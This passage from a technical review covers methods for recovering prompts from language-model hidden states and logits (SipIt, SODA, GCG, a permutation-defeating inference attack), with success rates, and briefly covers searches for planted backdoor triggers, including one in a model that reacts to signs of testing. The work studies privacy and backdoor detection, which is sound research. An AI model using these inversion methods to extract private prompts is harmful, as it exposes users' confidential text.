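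A search that can choose both texts has more freedom than one that must match a recorded state. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) distinguish three tasks, as cryptographers do. Inversion starts with an output and looks for any input that produces it. A second-preimage search starts with an input and looks for a different one with the same output. Collision-finding looks for any two different inputs with the same output, so it is no harder than the other two tasks and often easier. Even if many searches fail to find a second text for one recorded state, other pairs of texts may still collide.

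A later paper, *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026), shows that the difficulty of finding different inputs with matching outputs depends on the activation function. It covers random one-layer networks with inputs and outputs of −1 or 1. If the function is flat above a low enough threshold and the network has few enough outputs, a simple algorithm can find two very different inputs that push every unit onto the flat part, so the outputs match. If the function switches between −1 and 1 many times over a wide range, algorithms that choose the inputs one number at a time almost always fail.

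A sparse latent resembles the easy case because it is flat at zero on most text. A complete hidden state has no such flat region, but it is computed by several layers with trained weights, so neither result shows how hard a collision search would be in a language model.

### What tolerance to report

A fixed cutoff can be misleading. Besides the distance threshold of 0.000001, Nikolaou and colleagues used a standard software test that treats two states as different if even one pair among their thousands of corresponding numbers differs by more than about 0.001%. Neighboring bf16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so in that format the test practically requires exact equality.

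A threshold of 0.000001 may even reject the original prompt, because rounding alone can produce larger differences. When Słowikowski and Majewski correctly recovered a prompt from GPT-2's hidden states, the mean squared errors at its ten positions added up to about 10⁻¹¹. Each hidden state has 768 numbers, so the distance would be about 0.00009 if all the error were at one position, or about 0.00003 at each position if it were spread evenly.

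For prompts with at least one wrong token, the total error was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the text. Together with the average margin of 4.64, this leaves a wide gap between correct and incorrect tokens in GPT-2, so tolerances of 0.001 and 0.1 would usually give the same answer when the prefix is known. The gap may be much narrower for a model running in bf16, because rounding each number can move a state with norm 100 by up to about 0.4.

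A researcher can set the tolerance by running the model on the same text several times, with different batch sizes, and measuring how far apart the states are. The tolerance for an exact match to a recorded state should be slightly above this noise. For SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues also suggest either calibrating the tolerance on other hidden states from the same layer or starting with a small one and increasing it only if no token matches.

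The final distance is more informative than "match" or "no match". It should come with the layer, the token position, the numerical precision and three figures for comparison: the noise between repeated runs, the average length of the states, and the distance from the target to the nearest passage in an ordinary dataset. Suppose a search ends 2 away from its target, the noise is 0.0001, the average length is 200, and the nearest of 100,000 passages is 15 away. The text is an unusually close match, but its distance from the target is 20,000 times the noise, so it is almost certainly not the original prompt.

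Two errors of the same size can also affect the model differently, depending on their direction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) compares the directions that carry recoverable information about the input with those that the model uses for its predictions. Two texts with nearly identical activations may still produce different outputs, which comparing their next-token probabilities would reveal. If the search targeted only a neuron or latent, the researcher should report a match only for that feature, unless they also measured the distance between the complete states.

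## How often a search recovers a known prompt

To measure how often a search finds the original prompt, and not just a text with a similar activation, researchers test it on prompts they already know. They run the model on a prompt and record an activation. The search program gets only the activation, the model's weights and usually the number of tokens. The researchers then compare its result with the original prompt.

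### Measuring recovery

Exact match, the strictest measure, requires every token of the original in the right position. Token accuracy is the share of positions with the right token. Suppose the hidden prompt is "The cat sat on the mat":

| Found text | Exact match | Token accuracy | Original tokens found in any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sat on the mat | Yes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A cat sat on the mat | No | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
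| cat sat on the mat again | No | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The last text has a token accuracy of zero because every word is one position too early, but it would score close to the maximum on a measure of token overlap. Dong and colleagues used one such measure, F1, and reported a score of 86.9 out of 100 for their 4,112-token prompt. Roughly one token in eight was wrong or missing, so the result was readable but far from an exact match.

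Exact match becomes harder as prompts get longer. If each token independently has a 95% chance of being right, the search recovers a 20-token prompt exactly only 36% of the time. At 99% per token, this rises to 82%.

Some papers also report how similar the recovered and original prompts are in meaning, using vectors from a separate embedding model. These scores need a baseline, because in one test by Skapars and colleagues, a method that got essentially no tokens right still had an average similarity of 61.5%.

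Behavioral equivalence ignores the wording and asks whether the two prompts have the same effect on the model's output. Melamed and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d = average of [log P(text | original prompt) − log P(text | found prompt)],

where the average is over texts that the model generates from the original prompt. A divergence of 4.4, the figure for their garbled prompt about star formation, means that a typical output of the original prompt is e^4.4 ≈ 81 times less probable after the garbled one.

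### Comparing the losses

A search may return the wrong text because it was too weak or because more than one text fits the target. The experimenter can tell which by comparing the loss of the hidden prompt with the loss of the text the search found.

| Text found | Its loss compared with the original's | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | The same | The search succeeded |
| A different text | Higher | The search failed, since a better text exists |
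| A different text | Equal, within numerical noise | The target did not single out the prompt |
| A different text | Lower | The loss favors another text over the original |

Suppose a search tries to recover a prompt on which a latent's activation was 6. It minimizes the loss (a − 6)², where a is the latent's activation on the candidate text. If the search returns an unrelated text with an activation of 6, both texts have zero loss, so running the search for longer would not help. The experimenter would have to record more of the model's internal state to tell them apart. Now suppose the target is a whole hidden state and the search stops far from it. If rerunning the original prompt gives almost no error, the target distinguishes the two texts, and a better search might recover the prompt.

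The original prompt's squared distance to its own recorded state is zero, apart from numerical noise, so a different text can have a lower loss than the original only because of that noise. If the loss also includes a fluency penalty, a different text can more easily have a lower loss.

When the target is a recorded hidden state, a final loss well above the noise means the search failed, even if the original prompt isn't available. This check isn't possible when the search maximizes a neuron's activation, because the maximum is unknown.

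A failed search is harder to interpret when the experimenter doesn't know whether a matching prompt exists or how long it is. Skapars and colleagues recovered 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. They suggest that if the same search fails on a new output, one can be 90% confident that no four-token prompt produced it, but the right level of confidence also depends on how likely a four-token prompt was before the search. If that probability was 50%, a failed search lowers it to 9%. If it was 90%, a failed search lowers it only to 47%.

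### Recovering a prompt from the states at every position

Recovery is easiest when the experimenter has recorded the hidden state at every position. SipIt, the algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, can then recover the prompt one token at a time:

1. Start with an empty text and choose a tolerance.
2. At the next position, place a continuous vector after the tokens recovered so far.
3. Run the model on this input and compute the gradient of the squared distance between its state at that position and the recorded one. Move the vector a step against the gradient.
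4. Find the untested vocabulary token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. Run the model on the recovered text followed by that token.
5. If the resulting state is within the tolerance of the recorded one, keep the token and go to the next position. Otherwise, mark the token as tested and return to step 3.
6. Stop after the last position.

The gradient affects only the order in which SipIt tries tokens. Even if that order is poor, SipIt eventually reaches the right token because it never tests the same one twice at a position. To keep the vector from drifting, Nikolaou and colleagues cap the gradient's size and move the vector to the nearest untested token's embedding after every 50 candidates. Recovery is guaranteed as long as any noise is smaller than half the separation margin.

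The test of SipIt on GPT-2 Small used 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. About 90 were meaningful sentences and the rest were random token sequences.

| Method | Tokens recovered | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 100% | 28 seconds |
| The same search in random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| Adapted PEZ | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

A search in random order tests half the vocabulary at each position on average, or about 500,000 tokens per prompt. At the same speed, 28 seconds would allow about 180 tests per position, though SipIt also uses some of that time to compute gradients. Its times had a standard deviation of 36 seconds, so some prompts took much longer than average.

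The comparison with PEZ is less informative, because PEZ's failure is weak evidence of how well SipIt uses gradients. PEZ was designed to match image and text vectors, so Nikolaou and colleagues replaced its loss with the squared distance between hidden states and ran it for about 251,000 steps per prompt. But PEZ updates all the tokens together, and they mention no change to this, so it apparently did not use the position-by-position structure. A random-order search without gradients recovered every prompt by using that structure.

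SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to 4 bits. This took an average of 112 seconds per prompt in Mistral and 549 in Llama, whose vocabulary is four times larger. In experiments on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the time increased only slightly from the first layer to the last. Testing each candidate token takes more computation at deeper layers, but Nikolaou and colleagues think the search may also need fewer tests there.

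#### Guessing the next token with a language model

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a few months before SipIt, describes a similar search without gradients. The search tries tokens from most to least likely, as predicted by a language model from the text recovered so far. It accepts the first token whose state is within a tolerance of the recorded one. If none is close enough, it takes the token in the whole vocabulary whose state is closest.

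This ordering reduced the average number of tests to about 100 per position, a more than thousandfold speedup over testing half the vocabulary. A 50-token prompt usually took about two minutes. The advantage would mostly disappear on random token sequences, which a language model can't predict.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 web passages of up to 50 tokens, at six layers of two models. They recovered every passage exactly in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.1 8B they recovered every passage at the first four layers tested, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The passages were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized them. A smaller trial with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

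The rare errors came from accepting a token too soon. If the text contained an unexpected newline or hyphen, or an accidental repetition such as "the price price was high", the language model might rank a wrong token first. The search accepted that token if its state was within the tolerance, even though the right token usually matched more closely. Comparing the whole vocabulary before choosing would avoid these errors but take much longer.

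Thomas and colleagues tuned the tolerance on 50 other prompts for each layer. A tolerance that is too loose would quickly make recovery impossible. If two tokens fitted at every position, a 50-token prompt would have 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) possible reconstructions. The results show that this rarely happens.

Thomas and colleagues extended the method to hidden states whose numbers or positions had been shuffled to protect the text, and it still recovered nearly all the prompts.

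#### Choosing each token only once

Słowikowski and Majewski changed the method to optimize the continuous vector for up to K steps before testing any tokens, rather than testing one after every gradient step. It then tests up to C of the nearest tokens and commits to the first that reproduces the recorded state. If none does, it takes the nearest one.

They used ten-token passages and the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small:

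| Setting | Steps (K) | Candidates (C) | Text | Prompts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 100 | 10.0% |
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Web pages | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | Web pages | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | Web pages | 200 | 97.5% |

Recovery rose from 66.9% to 97.5% in the high-accuracy setting, which used more candidates and twice as many steps. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise to the candidates, but the additional steps probably account for a good part of it, since a separate test with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates gave about 84%. The 66.9% and 97.5% figures also come from samples of different sizes. On the same 100 prompts, the two settings recovered 73% and 96%, and SipIt recovered all of them.

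SipIt was also 27 to 47 times faster in that comparison, because it stopped as soon as a token matched. The high-accuracy setting may have to test 10,000 tokens, a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, at a difficult position.

In the baseline run, the search got 542 tokens wrong. In 417 of these cases, the correct token began with a space, as most GPT-2 tokens that start a word do. The search failed most often on common tokens with many close neighbors in the embedding matrix, including "the", "and", "of" and the comma. It made far fewer errors on names, technical terms and digits.

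Errors also cluster. The search got 542 of 4,500 tokens wrong, for a token accuracy of about 88%. If the errors had been independent, it would have recovered only 28% of the prompts perfectly, rather than 66.9%. A wrong token changes every later hidden state, so even the correct next token no longer reproduces the recorded state exactly, and the search is more likely to make another mistake.

The loss jumps at the first wrong token, so a program could stop there, test the rest of the vocabulary, and continue with the right token. Słowikowski and Majewski use the jump only to detect failures.

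### Recovering a prompt from a single state

A search that has only the final hidden state can't confirm tokens one at a time, so it has to choose them all together, as GCG does. Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient method for this case.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often GCG recovers a known prompt from a single hidden state recorded from that prompt. Akar used GCG's search to match hidden states, but those states were steered, so they had no original prompt to recover. The available evidence comes from closely related targets.

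#### Matching the scores for the next token

In the closest test, Skapars and colleagues compared GCG with SODA, their method for optimizing blends of tokens. The target was the full set of logits for the next token. A model computes its logits by normalizing the last-layer state at the final position and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. In GPT-2, the 50,257 logits therefore carry essentially the same information as the normalized state of 768 numbers. Targeting the state directly would weight errors in it differently, so GCG might do somewhat better or worse. The test doesn't cover earlier layers.

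Skapars and colleagues tested SODA, GCG and ARCA on TinyStories-33M, using 1,000 random token sequences of each length from one to ten as prompts. They gave GCG and ARCA about as much computing time as SODA.

| Method | Exact match | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Soft tokens corrected from left to right | 19.7% | 30.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 17.7% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 29.1% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 15.9% |

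A tenth of the prompts had only one token. A method that recovered all of those and nothing longer would score 10%, so GCG and ARCA may have recovered very few longer prompts. GCG's token accuracy shows that it often found part of a prompt. It got more tokens right than PEZ but recovered fewer whole prompts, which is consistent with a search that makes some progress and then gets stuck.

Whenever SODA brought the loss to zero, it had found the original prompt, even in tests where the experimenters gave it the wrong prompt length. The target therefore singled out the prompt, and SODA failed because its search did not find it.

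When the target was 25 tokens of output text without any logits, SODA recovered only 3.6% of the prompts and GCG only 1.7%. Many prompts can produce the same text, so a search can match the text without finding the original prompt.

SODA can recover very short prompts from a small share of the logits. With 1,000 search steps, it recovered 99.9% of prompts of up to three tokens from all 50,257 logits of one output token, 91.8% from the highest 100 logits, and 34.7% from the highest ten.

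#### How recovery depends on length and vocabulary

SODA's success rate fell sharply beyond a certain prompt length:

| Prompt length in tokens | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 92.2% | 42.4% |
| 7 | 86.7% | 29.4% | 32.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-2 XL has about 18 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but prompts were about equally hard to recover from both. Recovery was much harder from Qwen2.5-3B, probably because its vocabulary is three times larger. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which has the same vocabulary, was also harder than GPT-2 XL at every length. Skapars and colleagues used the same number of steps for all the models, so the larger ones still required more computing time.

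In GPT-2 Small, prompts were much easier to recover from the hidden states at all positions than from the logits at the last position alone. SipIt recovered every 20-token prompt from the hidden states, including the random ones, while SODA recovered only two in a thousand random ten-token prompts from the logits.

SODA recovers natural text more often than random tokens. In tests on TinyStories-33M with prompts of up to ten tokens, it recovered 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories like those in the model's training data, and 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments. Adding a fluency penalty helps only if the hidden prompt is fluent. It raised the rates for stories and comments slightly, to 98.1% and 88.7%, but reduced the rate for random prompts from 79.5% to 75.3%.

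Słowikowski and Majewski, by contrast, think random strings, such as generated passwords, may be easier to recover than ordinary language. Their method finds one token at a time, so unusual tokens are easier to find because they have fewer close neighbors. SODA has to find all the tokens at once from a single set of logits, and Skapars and colleagues suspect that those logits carry more information about the kind of text the model learned to predict.

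Searches still rarely recover longer prompts. With several restarts, SODA recovered some natural prompts of up to 17 tokens. But none of the tested methods, including SODA, fully recovered any of 5,000 synthetic texts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained made-up personal details. Token accuracy on these texts was 2.6% for SODA and 0.8% for GCG.

#### Inverting hidden states with soft tokens

Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, tested recovery from hidden states by searching all the tokens together, but used soft tokens rather than GCG. He started from random input vectors and followed the gradient for 500 steps to bring their last-layer states closer to the recorded ones. He then converted the vectors to tokens and counted the positions where they differed from the original. The target was the states at all positions in one version and only the state at the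 last position in another.

One study compared small eight-layer transformers and masked mixers, which replace attention with fixed weights for combining information from earlier positions, on children's stories. When the target was the states at all positions, the search recovered little or nothing from the transformers, although training improved the results somewhat. It recovered nearly everything from untrained masked mixers, and still did so from the larger ones after training. When the target was only the last state, the search also recovered much more from masked mixers than from transformers, but neither gave accurate results for long texts, such as those with 512 tokens.

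SipIt and the method of Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly every prompt, position by position, from the hidden states at all positions. At least for the models they cover, these results contradict Badger's conclusion that transformers lose most of the information about their input. A better explanation for Badger's results is that many different soft tokens can produce almost the same states, and the search usually finds ones that don't correspond to the original text.

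His procedure includes a version of the loss comparison. He added slight noise to the original prompt's input vectors, measured how much this changed the hidden states, and used that change as the threshold for a successful match. A search that passes this threshold but returns the wrong tokens has found a different soft input that fits, but the converted tokens may have a much higher loss. Running the model on those tokens would show whether they fit too.

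### Recovering hidden triggers

In some experiments, researchers train a model to behave unusually when a certain trigger appears, then search for text that produces that behavior. They know the trigger in advance, but the search target is usually an output rather than a recorded activation.

In the password test by Graham and colleagues, EPO succeeded on the one-word password 5.1% of the time and GCG 2.5%. Both rates are far above chance, since a random 20-token text would contain a given token of Gemma's vocabulary less than 0.01% of the time. But each rate comes from only about 50 texts, so the difference is one or two texts, too few to tell reliably which method is better.

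Exact match is a less suitable measure when many texts can act as the trigger. One model produced a fixed phrase in response to news headlines from after a certain date. Graham and colleagues rated each found text from 0 to 10 for how well it resembled such a headline. EPO averaged 1.1 and GCG zero. Still, some of EPO's texts pointed to the right period by mentioning the war in Ukraine, AI chips or Meta, a company name that dates from 2021. Sometimes a single token was enough to produce the phrase, so the search could succeed without constructing a complete headline.

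For the model that reacts to signs of testing, GPT-4o received three real triggers and one text found by search, and had to pick the odd one out. When EPO targeted the model's answers, none of the texts it found passed this test. EPO did better when it targeted a probe direction, which is the most direct evidence that an internal target can help recover a trigger, although the probe needed real examples of the trigger.

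In a preliminary test, SODA found six planted triggers in a public test model within 1,000 steps, matching the strings used in training exactly. These results can't be compared directly with those for EPO and GCG because the models and triggers were different.

### Prompts with the same effect

Melamed and colleagues also used an output target to search for known prompts, but they judged the results by their effect on the model. The known prompts were 100 instructions for Vicuna 7B.

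In all 100 cases, the original prompt had a lower divergence than the one GCG alone found, whether GCG started from arbitrary tokens or from GPT-4's guess. The original's divergence is zero by definition, so GCG missed a better solution every time. With a fluency penalty, the original's win rate was 99%. Ties counted as half a win, so the remaining 1% could mean that the search found a perfect match twice.

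The garbled prompts often contained pieces of the original. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GCG found a string that included "aerate soil" and "ways", with a divergence of 3.7. For a request to create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform, it recovered the phrase "data model for a driver on a car", with a divergence of only 1.6. Token accuracy could fail to count such pieces if they were in the wrong position.

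Many of these prompts still worked. Melamed and colleagues gave Vicuna 7B the prompts that GCG had developed starting from GPT-4's guesses, and asked GPT-4 whether the replies answered the original instructions. GPT-4 gave the highest of three ratings to 71 of Vicuna's 100 replies, and to 75 of Gemini Pro's replies to the same prompts. Some of this success may come from GPT-4's guesses rather than from GCG.
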